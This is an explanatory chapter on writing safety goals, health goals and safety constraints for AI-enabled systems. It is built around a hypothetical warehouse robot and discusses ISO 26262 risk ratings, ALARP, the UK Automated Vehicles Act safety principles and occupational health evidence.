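# Safety requirements for AI systems: setting goals and constraints before design

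## Harm, hazard and risk in systems that contain AI

A safety requirement is a testable demand on a machine, a program or a way of working, meant to prevent harm to people. Engineers have long written such requirements for aircraft, reactors and railways, and the results can be very good. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, puts the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew once a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer with almost 40 years in the field, recalls in a column for Communications of the ACM that, with few exceptions, software did not directly control dangerous machinery until about 1980. Some of that software now learns its behaviour from examples, and established safety methods suit it poorly.

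Before anyone designs a system that contains AI, people can try to decide which harms it must prevent, how reliably it must prevent them, and which states it must never enter. To do that, they need precise meanings for a few words that people use loosely in everyday speech.

### A warehouse robot

In a hypothetical warehouse, a wheeled robot carries goods between the shelves at 2 metres per second, about the pace of a slow jog. Workers walk the same aisles and collect items by hand. A camera on the robot sends images to a detector, a program that identifies people in them, and the robot brakes when the detector's output shows a person ahead. The same software also sets the workers' picking rate, the number of items each must collect per hour.

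This software can hurt people suddenly or gradually. The robot may run into someone and injure them in a second. Or the picking rate may be so high that months of hurried lifting wear out people's backs and shoulders, or constant pressure makes them ill. In these gradual cases, nobody can identify a single accident that caused the harm.

### Harm, hazard and risk

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft standards, defines *harm* as injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. The guide can also apply to long-term health consequences, such as a worn shoulder.

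Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on a hazard analysis method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), use a broader term, "loss", for anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A loss may be a death, a failed mission, a ruined reputation or a leak of sensitive information. Someone therefore has to decide which losses to list. Leveson and Thomas say this may be management, regulators or customers, and that they should decide before any analysis begins. If nobody at the warehouse lists strain injuries, the analysis of the robot can be completed without considering the picking rate.

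ISO and IEC define a *hazard* as a potential source of harm, which is broad enough to include a moving robot, a sharp edge or a drum of solvent. Leveson and Thomas use a stricter definition that is more useful for design: a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some set of worst-case conditions around it. In their example, people die if a nuclear power plant releases radioactive material while a town lies nearby and the wind blows towards it. Engineers cannot control the wind and may have had no say in where the town stands, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the harm. They can build the plant to meet a requirement that it shall not release radioactive material, whereas meeting a requirement that nobody in the town shall die would depend partly on the weather. They must also assume that the wind blows towards the town,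 so a release is a hazard even on a day when the wind blows out to sea.

Leveson and Thomas exclude from this definition any state that the system must enter to do its work. Being in flight is therefore not a hazard for an aircraft, even though it may crash. They also exclude causes, so "brake failure" is not a hazard because it describes a single component and is only one of many ways the system could become dangerous.

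It is easy to include a cause in the wording of a hazard. In the chapter *Safety* of *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook on building software around trained models, Kästner (2025) gives the hazard of a pavement delivery robot "going too fast while not recognizing pedestrians". He then lists possible causes: a misjudged speed for the road, a wrong output from the pedestrian detector, a bug in the speed controller, and faulty brakes. By Leveson and Thomas's test, his wording already contains a cause, the failure to recognise pedestrians. A robot that recognises a pedestrian but cannot stop is just as dangerous. For the warehouse, a better wording is that the robot comes so close to a worker, at such a speed, that contact would injure the worker. This wording doesn't mention cameras, so it also covers brake failures. The other hazard in the warehouse is a pace of work from which the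 workers' bodies do not recover between shifts.

*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO and IEC divide likelihood into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a harmful event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the warehouse, these are how often workers cross the robot's path, how often it then fails to stop, and how often they manage to jump aside. Designers can work on each of these. Separate aisles reduce exposure, while a slower robot gives people more time to move and also hits them less hard. Engineers commonly rank hazards by multiplying likelihood by severity, and Kästner thinks rough grades such as "unlikely" and "very severe" are usually enough for this. Because some risk always remains, ISO and IEC define *safety* as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Someone must therefore state a tolerable level, called the acceptance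 criterion.

Leveson distrusts the numbers that engineers put on likelihood. She writes in Communications of the ACM that she has examined hundreds of accident reports, and that in virtually every case a probabilistic assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. Her sample cannot show how often such assessments are right, since it excludes systems that never had an accident. Her other argument, which does not depend on the sample, is that most of these assessments count only random hardware failures and treat them as independent. A flaw in software logic is not random, because the program goes wrong whenever the same circumstances recur. Learned components complicate this argument, because an engineer can measure how often a detector misses objects in test images. That rate applies to images like those in the test, and the images in the warehouse may be different.

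### Why a person detector is neither safe nor unsafe

If the detector misses one person in a hundred, its errors are a nuisance in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but they may lead to a broken leg if the detector controls the robot's brakes. Developers use this difference in risk when they run a learned component in "shadow mode", where it processes real data from the field but its outputs have no safety-relevant effect on the machine. *CUBICS* (2026), a framework for estimating the performance of such components, takes this practice as its background.

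Safety is therefore a property of the *AI-enabled system*, meaning the whole arrangement of machines, software, people and procedures in which the learned component works. In Communications of the ACM, Leveson gives the example of navigation software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, causing an explosion and the loss of a satellite. Methods for arguing that learned components are safe now take account of this. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) builds on one such method, AMLAS, under which a safety argument is meaningful only when it is based on the wider system and the context in which that system operates.

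A system can therefore destroy itself even when every part meets its specification. Leveson and Thomas give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as sensors on the landing legs signalled touchdown. The legs produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor, and it shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

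Leveson says that software cannot be unsafe at all, because it releases only bits and physical harm usually takes physical energy. That argument applies better to the robot than to the picking rate. Sadowski (2025), in *You vs. the Robot Factory*, an article for occupational health specialists, separates the two cases. An algorithm that drives a forklift changes the risk of a collision, a hazard that existed before algorithms did. An algorithm that organises work can create a psychosocial hazard directly, for example by forcing people to work at its pace, and stress and its effects on health may follow. Sadowski bases this distinction on an informal review of the literature and conversations with colleagues, and offers it as a starting point for research, without measuring the size of the effect. The distinction is compatible with the view that safety is a property of the whole system. A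 picking rate does little damage if managers treat it as a suggestion but may do a lot if they enforce it with dismissals, so the system to be analysed has to include the managers.

Three related ideas are often used in place of safety, but none is an adequate substitute. One is *reliability*, which is how consistently a thing performs as specified. Leveson gives the example of a gun that is equally reliable whether it is fired in an empty desert or a crowded shopping mall, though firing it in the mall is far more dangerous. Improving reliability can even make an accident worse. Kästner uses another of Leveson's examples, a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion more violent. A relief valve protects people even if the walls are thin.

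*Accuracy*, the share of a model's outputs that are correct on some set of test cases, contributes to reliability, but it is far lower than safety engineers are used to. The National Academies note that an error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while critical subsystems in established practice have failure rates below one in a billion. The first figure is a rate of wrong labels and the second a rate of failures in service, but the gap is still enormous. The committee considers it essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone, so the rest of the system has to make up the difference.

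*Security* concerns people who intend to do damage. Researchers have caused a model to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting small stickers on it. Rain on the lens might cause an equally bad error without anyone intending it. Safety and security overlap when an attack produces a hazard, as in one of Sadowski's cases, where a hacker alters a factory's ventilation system so that workers breathe in chemicals.

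### What takes the place of a specification

A *learned component* is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A programmer can specify that the robot's brake controller must apply the brakes whenever the detector reports a person ahead, and a reviewer can check the code against that specification. The detector, a learned component, has no such specification. The National Academies ask how one would specify that an image contains a car, and nobody has a good answer, because the input is a large grid of pixel values and cars come in many shapes, colours and positions.

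So developers show the program examples of what they want. They collect images, and annotators draw a box around each object and label it. A training algorithm then adjusts a network's millions or billions of numerical parameters to make a "loss function" as small as it can. The loss function is the training objective, a formula that scores the network's errors on the training images, such as missed people, misclassified objects and misplaced boxes. ("Loss" here is unrelated to losses in Leveson and Thomas's sense.) The score rarely reaches zero, and even a score of zero would not guarantee that the network will process the next image correctly.

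The examples and the objective together serve as a specification. It is incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input, so for inputs the examples don't cover, developers assume that similar inputs call for similar outputs. Examples can also specify things that nobody intended. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. If an annotator forgets to draw a box, the network learns from a wrong answer. Training also tends to sacrifice rare cases to common ones, so a detector trained on thousands of standing workers and a dozen kneeling ones can reach a low loss while still missing people who kneel. Kästner concludes that engineers should treat every learned model as an unreliable component and design the system to withstand its mistakes.

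The detector has no written specification of its own, but safety requirements exist elsewhere. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for testing machines that contain learned parts, finds them scattered across regulations, engineering documents, operating procedures, incident reports and unstated expectations. Little of this material is about pixels, so someone has to work out what it requires of the detector.

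The task is hopeless for a detector that has to work everywhere, so engineers state an *operating domain*, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Road vehicles offer the most developed example. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the earlier draft required manufacturers to describe the system's geographic limits, the types and condition of road, the speed limits, the weather and lighting, and the other road users. The list for the warehouse would be shorter: the lighting, the floor, the robot's top speed, and who may be in the aisles.

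A stated domain helps only if the system stays inside it. The National Academies point out that the system may rely on machine learning to check this. For example, a car meant for motorways in daylight and good weather may use computer vision to check for fog, and a learned check will sometimes be wrong. New things also appear inside the domain, such as a type of vehicle that did not exist when the developers collected their images.

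### From harm to design

Getting from harm to design takes several steps, each justified by the one before. The people concerned name the harms, and analysts look for the hazards that lead to them. A safety goal then states which harm or hazard the system must prevent and how reliably; a health goal does the same for damage that builds up slowly. A safety constraint sets a condition that the system must meet so that the hazard does not arise. A safety requirement places a testable demand on one part, such as the distance at which the detector must find a worker. Design, the choice of cameras, brakes and staffing, comes last. In the warehouse, one such chain begins with a crushed foot and leads to the robot's speed and its distance from people. Another begins with a worn shoulder and leads to the picking rate, without involving a camera. The chains can conflict because a robot that slows down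 around people delivers fewer goods per hour, and software that also sets the picking rate could make up the shortfall by making the workers pick faster.

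## Safety goals and health goals

A safety goal is a top-level statement of the harm or hazard that a system must prevent, and how reliably, without naming a technical solution. One for the warehouse robot might read: "The robot shall not come so close to a worker, at such a speed, that contact would injure the worker, more than once in ten million hours of operation." The figure is only an illustration, but the goal is complete. "The robot shall be safe" does not identify a hazard. "The robot shall carry two laser scanners" doesn't either, and it commits the designers to scanners before anyone has asked whether a fence would be enough. "The robot shall never endanger a worker" comes closer, but no machine whose brakes can fail will meet it, and people soon stop consulting a goal they know is unattainable.

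A health goal has the same form as a safety goal and concerns illness, strain or psychological harm. Its level is much harder to set, mainly because the harm takes so long to appear.

### Three professions, one word

Car engineers use the term "safety goal" in its narrowest sense. In ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, a safety goal is a top-level safety requirement that results from hazard analysis and risk assessment for the whole vehicle. Engineers take a function, such as automatic emergency braking, list the ways it could malfunction, and consider each malfunction in different driving situations, such as in town, on a wet motorway or in a car park. They rate the danger of each combination and write a goal for every one above a threshold. The goal describes what the vehicle must or must not do without specifying the technology. The assurance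 required is expressed as a letter from A to D, which sets how much rigour the engineers must apply rather than how many injuries are permitted.

Requirements engineers, who work out what software should do before anyone writes it, call any objective of a system a "goal", whether or not it concerns safety. In his survey of their methods, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001), Axel van Lamsweerde counts people and devices as parts of the system along with the software. He sorts goals by the behaviour they require. An "achieve" goal requires something to happen eventually, such as the delivery of an order. A "maintain" goal requires a condition to hold throughout, such as train doors staying closed while the train moves. An "avoid" goal rules a condition out. In the temporal logic these engineers use, the avoid goal for a hazard H is □¬H, meaning that H never occurs. For an order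 O and its delivery D, the achieve goal is O ⇒ ◇D, meaning that whenever there is an order, delivery eventually follows.

The notation shows more clearly than the car engineers' definition that a robot can satisfy □¬H by never moving, although it then delivers nothing. Nearly all safety goals are maintain or avoid goals, so analysts have to write the achieve goals beside them and look for conflicts. Otherwise, the pressure to deliver will settle those conflicts later without anyone having decided how. The notation is also too strict for a learned detector, because "at every moment" allows no exceptions and the detector will soon produce some. Letier and van Lamsweerde's *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering* (2004) addresses this by attaching a probability to a goal, so that engineers can require it to hold in a stated share of cases.

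Safety has a broader meaning in occupational health. *Integrating occupational health and safety into the artificial intelligence system life cycle* (Bierbrier and Jetha, 2026) describes health and safety goals for each phase of an AI system's life, from defining the problem to retiring the system. Its strategies for reaching them include designing the system with workers, collecting data equitably, and monitoring and retraining the model once it is in use. *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers*, a plain-language summary from the Toronto-based Institute for Work & Health, which produced the research, divides the life cycle into seven points. At the first, where an organisation defines the system's purpose, the institute asks whether the technology will speed up a factory worker's job to an unmanageable level. It advises matching the system's pace to human capabilities to avoid physical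 strain or mental fatigue.

That advice is nearly a health goal, since it identifies the harm and leaves the technology open, but it lacks a level. Other advice at the same point, such as carrying out an impact assessment, describes an activity, and a firm can complete an assessment and go on injuring people. The framework is also preliminary, because Bierbrier and Jetha assembled it from existing literature and practical resources and did not trial it in workplaces. Still, it includes the need to revisit goals, which the other two traditions underplay. Car engineers write their safety goals at the concept stage of a vehicle that changes little afterwards, whereas a warehouse may retrain its scheduling software every month and has to return to the goal each time.

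### Rating a false alarm at 120 kilometres per hour

Suppose a car's automatic emergency braking system applies the brakes with full force at 120 kilometres per hour on a motorway, though the road ahead is empty. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 rate this event on three scales.

| Factor | Scale | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries, survival uncertain) | S3 | A lorry may run into the back of the car at high speed |
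| Exposure | E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability) | E4 | Motorway traffic can account for more than a tenth of a car's operating time |
| Controllability | C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable) | C3 | Fewer than nine in ten of the people involved could be expected to avoid the crash |

A table in the standard converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Adding their digits gives the same answer. Here the total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, the maximum, which means ASIL D. A total of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the total is lower, or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough. The safety goal might then read: "The vehicle shall not brake fully at speed unless a collision is imminent (ASIL D)."

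For ASIL D, the target is for random hardware faults to violate the goal less than once per 100 million hours of operation, and the engineers must use the strictest methods for developing and reviewing the software. They do not have to assign the software a failure rate, which partly answers Leveson's complaint about probabilities for flaws that are not random. They also do not consider how often the brakes misfire when they choose the ASIL letter, because the letter determines how rare a misfire must become and the reasoning would be circular.

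The scoring requires judgement, so competent engineers can disagree about it. One may count only the time when another vehicle is close enough behind to hit the car, and lower the exposure to E3. The total then falls to 9 and the level to C, and the hardware target becomes ten times looser. Dividing the situation further (at night, in rain, with a lorry 30 metres behind) could lower the level to A. ISO 26262 prohibits a level of detail that lowers the ASIL inappropriately, but someone still has to judge what is inappropriate.

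Two features of the method matter more when a system has a learned component: its focus on malfunctions and its use of controllability. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a detector that mistakes the shadow of a bridge for a stationary lorry may have no fault in that sense, because it can work as its developers built it and still give a wrong answer. A companion standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers harm of this sort. Controllability assumes that somebody can take control. With a driver at the wheel, a missed obstacle is often less serious than a false alarm, because the driver can still brake. In a driverless car nobody can, so a missed obstacle becomes at least as serious. The warehouse robot has no driver either, so only the worker in the aisle can control the event, and that worker is probably looking at a shelf rather than the robot.

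### How safe is safe enough?

An ASIL specifies how much effort engineers should put into preventing a hazard, but not how much harm the public or the workforce should tolerate. The acceptance criterion defines that limit, and people have mostly set it in one of three ways.

British safety law relies on keeping risk *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). Whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the next measure would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. The Court of Appeal set out this test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. If padded bumpers for fifty warehouse robots cost £100,000 and would prevent five broken legs over the robots' lives, an employer would struggle to call £20,000 per injury prevented grossly disproportionate. ALARP is attractive because nobody may stop at "good enough"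 while a cheap improvement is available, and the duty grows as sensors become cheaper.

The party that pays for a safety measure usually decides whether it is worth the cost, while someone else bears the risk. An ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test alone would also permit a very dangerous system if making it safer were expensive enough. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore added a ceiling in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), setting the limit of tolerable risk at about one death a year per 1,000 workers. It put the level below which most people would not worry at one in a million a year. The ceiling is high, since a worker exposed to it for forty years would have roughly a 4 per cent chance of dying from the job.

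Railway engineers in France have used a different rule, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, which requires a new system to be, overall, at least as good as the one it replaces. One advantage is that the present system already has a record, so no theory is needed to set the standard. Another is that a regulator can't hold back an imperfect machine while a worse system goes on killing people. But the rule doesn't require any improvement on the present, so if the picking rate in a warehouse already wears out workers' shoulders, software that wears them out equally fast will pass.

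The word *globalement* raises a further difficulty, because total harm can fall while the risk to one group rises. In a hypothetical city, 90 car occupants and 10 cyclists suffer serious injuries each year. After driverless cars arrive, the figures are 60 and 20. The total has fallen by a fifth, but the risk to cyclists has doubled, and they don't get the benefit of riding in the cars. This change would satisfy any criterion that refers only to a total, whether the criterion is a comparison with the past or a numerical limit. ALARP does better only if someone calculates the risk to cyclists separately. One remedy is to set a criterion for each group as well as for the whole, though a small group has few accidents, so it may take years to show that its risk has gone up.

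The remaining method is to set a numerical target. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The same target applies to every manufacturer, and designers can divide it among the engines, controls and sensors before any of these exist, which makes it the most useful criterion at that stage. Critics argue that a number encourages false confidence because the calculation covers only the failures that the analysts thought of. A target can also be so strict that no feasible amount of testing would show whether a learned component meets it.

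These methods can be combined by setting a ceiling for every group and adding a duty to go lower where practicable. This avoids the worst faults of each method but requires more data and more argument.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies such criteria by requiring ministers to publish a statement of safety principles and setting two objectives for it. According to the National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*, authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads must be safer with the vehicles than without them. The first is a "no worse than" criterion, but Parliament chose an idealised driver for the comparison rather than the drivers now on the road.

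That choice means a manufacturer cannot defend its car by showing that it crashes as often as the average motorist. The average includes people who are tired or distracted, as Clinch and Chamberlayne point out in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous Vehicles*. The government's draft of June 2026, which contains ten principles, also addresses the cyclists in the imaginary city by saying that self-driving vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Where an assessment relies on comparisons with human drivers, the draft calls for data from comparable locations and circumstances that sufficiently represent Great Britain. An excellent record on the wide, regular streets of Phoenix would therefore be limited evidence of safety in London.

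The draft does not specify how to tell whether a vehicle has reached the required level. It describes behaviours, such as predicting hazards and keeping control of the vehicle, but gives no numerical targets. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a statement from the British technology industry's trade body, supports that approach and calls the standard "genuinely demanding". It also asks for further guidance on the principles, so even the firms that like the standard are unsure how assessors will apply it. An examiner who watches a car give a cyclist plenty of room cannot tell from this how many cyclists a fleet of such cars will hit in a year. The draft also does not specify when an increase in risk becomes disproportionate.

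Clinch and Chamberlayne, writing about the law firm Stewarts' response, also object to the wording. Under the draft, vehicles would "be considerate around" pedestrians, children and disabled people, which sounds weaker than careful and competent driving. They would also "seek" to minimise risk, whereas Stewarts would require active steps. The lawyers also regret that the draft does not expressly address cyber resilience, data collection or monitoring. According to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, the government thought cyber resilience did not need its own principle.

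A more basic difficulty, which better drafting will not remove, is that nobody keeps crash statistics for careful and competent drivers as a class. British courts have long asked whether a motorist's driving fell below that of a competent and careful driver, and magistrates answer that question every day about one person's conduct on one occasion. The Act uses the same phrase to set a *level of safety*, which sounds like a rate. Even careful and competent drivers sometimes crash, so the rate is not zero, and someone has to construct it, either by modelling an attentive driver or by removing drunk, drowsy and speeding drivers from the records. Each approach will produce a different rate.

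The measured difference in safety between robotaxis and human drivers depends on which crashes are counted, even when the cars and miles are the same. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (2024), a peer-reviewed paper by researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, compares the company's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. The robotaxis had 0.6 crashes with any reported injury per million miles and the humans 2.80, a reduction of 80 per cent. For crashes reported to the police, the reduction was 55 per cent. For all crashes with injury or property damage, the robotaxis did significantly better in three comparisons, and three others showed no significant difference. Much of the variation in the last group arises because people often don't report a scraped bumper, while Waymo has to report almost everything, so researchers must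 estimate the missing human crashes.

A peer-reviewed follow-up study covering 56.7 million miles (2025) found a stronger result for Waymo, with 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury and 92 per cent fewer involving injured pedestrians. The separate pedestrian figure is valuable because a total would hide any shift of risk onto pedestrians. However, Waymo employees did the analysis, and the record is too short to compare deaths. American drivers cause about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to cause fewer than one in 56.7 million miles.

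More importantly for the British standard, both papers compare robotaxis with human drivers in general, including impaired and distracted ones. In a 2022 study, Waymo's researchers simulated a driver who is never impaired and never looks away in a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes. The simulated driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent. Simulated crashes and road statistics measure different things, so the margins are not strictly comparable. But the robotaxi's advantage over an attentive driver looks much smaller than its advantage over the average driver, and the Act's standard is closer to the attentive driver.

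The statement is not yet in force. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and techUK reported in October that the Department for Transport would analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final text. Ministers will then use the statement when they authorise a vehicle and when they assess the performance of the whole self-driving fleet each year. Only the annual assessment, made once the vehicles are on the road, can draw on a British crash record. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* noted early in 2026 that many provisions of the Act had not yet come into force, while Waymo, Wayve and Baidu were bringing trials to London. The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) records that ministers laid regulations for passenger service permits before Parliament in April.

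### Why health goals are harder to write

After a collision, investigators may find the cause in the robot's log. A worn shoulder is harder to trace, because the warehouse may have updated its software several times before the shoulder hurts, and nobody can say which version did the damage. Jetha and Bowring (2026), in *How can occupational health and safety research adapt*, contrast AI with hazards such as chemicals, whose effect on a workplace can stay the same. A system that learns may keep changing its effect, and they fear that rigorous evidence will be obsolete by the time it is published. The delay also makes the goal harder to set. No trial before launch can last long enough to observe the harm, so the goal's writers must rely on early signs, such as fatigue that remains after a night's sleep.

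The shoulder pain could also have other causes, such as age, a second job, an old sports injury or badly placed shelves. An investigator can rarely attribute one person's pain to the picking rate and has to compare groups of workers. Those comparisons can mislead because people in pain tend to leave. The workers who remain after two years may be healthier than those who started, which would make a harmful pace look harmless. Epidemiologists call this the healthy worker effect. Jetha and Bowring add that workers often cannot tell that their tools use AI, even when it sets their pace. Many will therefore be unable to tell a researcher how AI has affected their health.

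Psychological harm does not show on an X-ray, so investigators depend largely on what people report, and a worker who expects to lose the job for complaining may report nothing. A pace of work that is bearable for someone who chose it may be oppressive for someone who had no say in it.

Finally, most of this harm depends on accumulated exposure, so a health goal has to include a period of time. An avoid goal such as □¬H applies at each moment, but a rate of 200 items an hour is not dangerous at any particular moment. It may be fine for an hour but harmful when kept up for ten hours a day over a year.

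*Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* (2026) gives the most thorough list of what safety and health goals might cover. Schulte, Kander and colleagues, many of them at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, carried out a scoping review, which maps published work on a question without estimating the size of an effect. They searched eight databases for work from 2010 to August 2025 and found 25,925 records. They read 622 in full and kept 216, including five that they found by hand. Of these, 89 were primary research, mostly cross-sectional studies, which observe people at a single point in time.

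The reviewers sorted this material into 14 categories of hazard. Job loss and reduced economic mobility had the most sources, at 120. Stress, fatigue and work-life imbalance from intensified work had 99, threats to workers' autonomy and voice had 93, and inappropriate monitoring and management had 60. Physical trauma, the kind of harm the robot could cause, had only 27. Of those, 11 were primary research, compared with 52 of the sources on intensified work.

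Schulte and colleagues warn that the counts reflect the volume of literature, not the magnitude or certainty of a hazard. The first author drew up the 14 categories before the review began, and the review neither added nor removed any. This is limited support for the categories, because the search was for literature that fit them. The team describes its quality check as a coarse filter, and 97 of the 99 sources on intensified work passed it. Cross-sectional studies also cannot easily show whether the pace of work made people ill or whether people who were already struggling found the pace harder. The review therefore works well as a checklist, and a warehouse that has considered only collisions has missed most of the list, but the review does not establish what level of strain the warehouse should accept.

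Evidence about picking rates is scarcer, and firms hold some of the best of it. In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee reported on an internal Amazon study called Project Elderwand. Amazon's analysts had found that the risk of back injury rose with the number of items a worker picked, and had put the upper limit at 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift. Amazon disputed the committee's account of its safety record. The figure applies to one kind of workstation and one kind of injury, so another warehouse could not simply copy it, but the study shows that an employer can investigate how picking rates affect injury risk.

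A health goal for the invented warehouse might read:

> The pace of work the system sets shall not cause or worsen strain injury, exhaustion or stress-related illness beyond the levels in the acceptance criteria, in any group of workers who do the job, over any shift, month or year.

One criterion could be that no more than 5% of workers in any group report, in a monthly anonymous survey, pain or fatigue that lasts into the next shift. Another could be that new strain injuries are no more frequent than in similar warehouses where people set the pace. Even if both criteria were met, the employer would keep reducing strain wherever the cost was not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The 5% figure is a placeholder that workers and health specialists would have to replace with one they could defend.

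The goal covers "any group" so that an average can't hide the results for older or smaller workers. It includes an absolute limit because the comparison with similar warehouses would be worthless if they were all injuring people too. The survey has to be anonymous, and someone other than the workers' managers should run it. The goal refers to pace rather than picking rate because software could keep the rate steady while sending people on longer walks between shelves. It doesn't set a maximum number of picks because a cap is only one way to meet the goal, and more staff, lower shelves or longer breaks might also work.

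### Who decides

Every criterion above includes a judgement that engineering cannot settle. For example, no measurement can show that lasting pain is acceptable in 5 per cent of workers but not in 6 per cent, so it matters who sets the limit and what gives them the right to set it.

At present, developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models largely choose their own safety thresholds. They told the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the evidence showed that companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements and lists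 missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first. This order makes sense because an inspector with access to a model, or a regulator with the power to halt one, still needs to know what counts as too dangerous.

The committee says the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. It wants to separate three jobs that developers now tend to combine. Ministers would set the limits, the AI Security Institute (the government's centre for testing models) would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The public would be entitled to know who set a limit, on what evidence, and how to challenge it.

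The argument for this rests on consent. A cyclist does not agree to share the road with a driverless car, and people who never use a chatbot may suffer from an attack that one helped to plan. An elected government is the nearest thing they have to a representative. But ministers also want growth, and the committee itself puts the possible gain at up to £400 billion after ten years. They may therefore set a weak limit for the same reason that a company would. Publishing the evidence and allowing a challenge would give some protection against this, and are probably the most important part of the proposal. It remains a proposal, because a select committee can only recommend laws.

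The Automated Vehicles Act already follows much of this pattern. Parliament chose the careful and competent driver as the standard, ministers are working out the principles, and Parliament will vote on the result. Such an elaborate process is hardly possible for each warehouse, but the state can set outer limits for every employer, and each employer then has to choose a goal within them. Bierbrier and Jetha would involve the workers in that choice through co-design. The case for involving them is that they bear the risk and know things the employer does not, such as which shelves hurt to reach and whether anyone will answer the monthly survey truthfully.

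## Safety constraints

A safety constraint is a condition that a system must satisfy to prevent a hazard or to reduce the harm to people if the hazard arises. One for the warehouse robot might read: "The robot must not come so close to a worker, at such a speed, that contact would injure the worker." In a simple case like this, the constraint is almost the same as the safety goal, but without the figure of once in ten million hours. The goal concerns results, and the people at risk can hold the owner to it. Constraints tell the system's designers what conditions to meet, and one goal usually needs several of them.

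A functional requirement describes what the system is for, such as bringing a parcel from the shelf to the packing table within three minutes. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes the aim of engineering as building a system that satisfies its mission while keeping to the constraints on how it does so. A constraint should leave open the choice of design solution, such as a laser scanner, a fence or a slower motor.

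Herring, Owens and colleagues (2007), in *Safety-Driven Model-Based System Engineering Methodology Part I*, distinguish the accident, hazard, constraint and design in an example about a Mars lander. The accident is an uncontrolled descent that destroys the craft, and the hazard is hitting the surface with a force above 100 newtons. The constraint is that the craft must keep its final descent below 10 metres per second. They set this constraint before choosing thrusters to slow the fall, gas-filled balloons to cushion it, and a velocity sensor so that the thrusters do not stop early. Another team might meet the same constraint with a larger parachute.

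Even here, the constraint is not fully separate from the design. How fast a lander may hit the ground depends on how strong it is, so whoever wrote "10 metres per second" already had some structure in mind. Herring and colleagues add another constraint, protection from impact, because the structure could also be damaged below that speed. A number in a constraint often depends on an assumption about the design, which the writer should record.

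### From losses to constraints

In Leveson and Thomas's handbook, the analysis starts with a list of losses supplied by the system's stakeholders. The analysts then list the hazards, note which losses each one can lead to, and rewrite each hazard as a constraint. For example, the hazard "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes the constraint "Aircraft must satisfy minimum separation standards". Each constraint cites its hazard, so anyone can trace it back to the losses.

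Inverting a hazard statement to make a constraint adds no information, but it gives designers something to enforce and testers something to try to break. The handbook's other form of constraint does add information. For each hazard, the analysts assume that it has occurred anyway and write what must happen next. For example, if two aircraft do come too close, the system must detect this and keep them from colliding. *Software System Safety*, a set of teaching slides (Leveson, 2004), gives an order of preference that explains why both forms are necessary. Engineers should eliminate a hazard if they can, otherwise make it rarer, then control it when it occurs, and finally limit the damage. Inverted hazards cover only the first two of these steps.

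For the warehouse, the result might look like this:

| Loss | Hazard | Constraint | If the hazard occurs anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | A robot comes so close to a person, at such a speed, that contact would injure the person | No robot may come that close at that speed | The system must detect it, take as much speed out of the contact as it can, and summon help |
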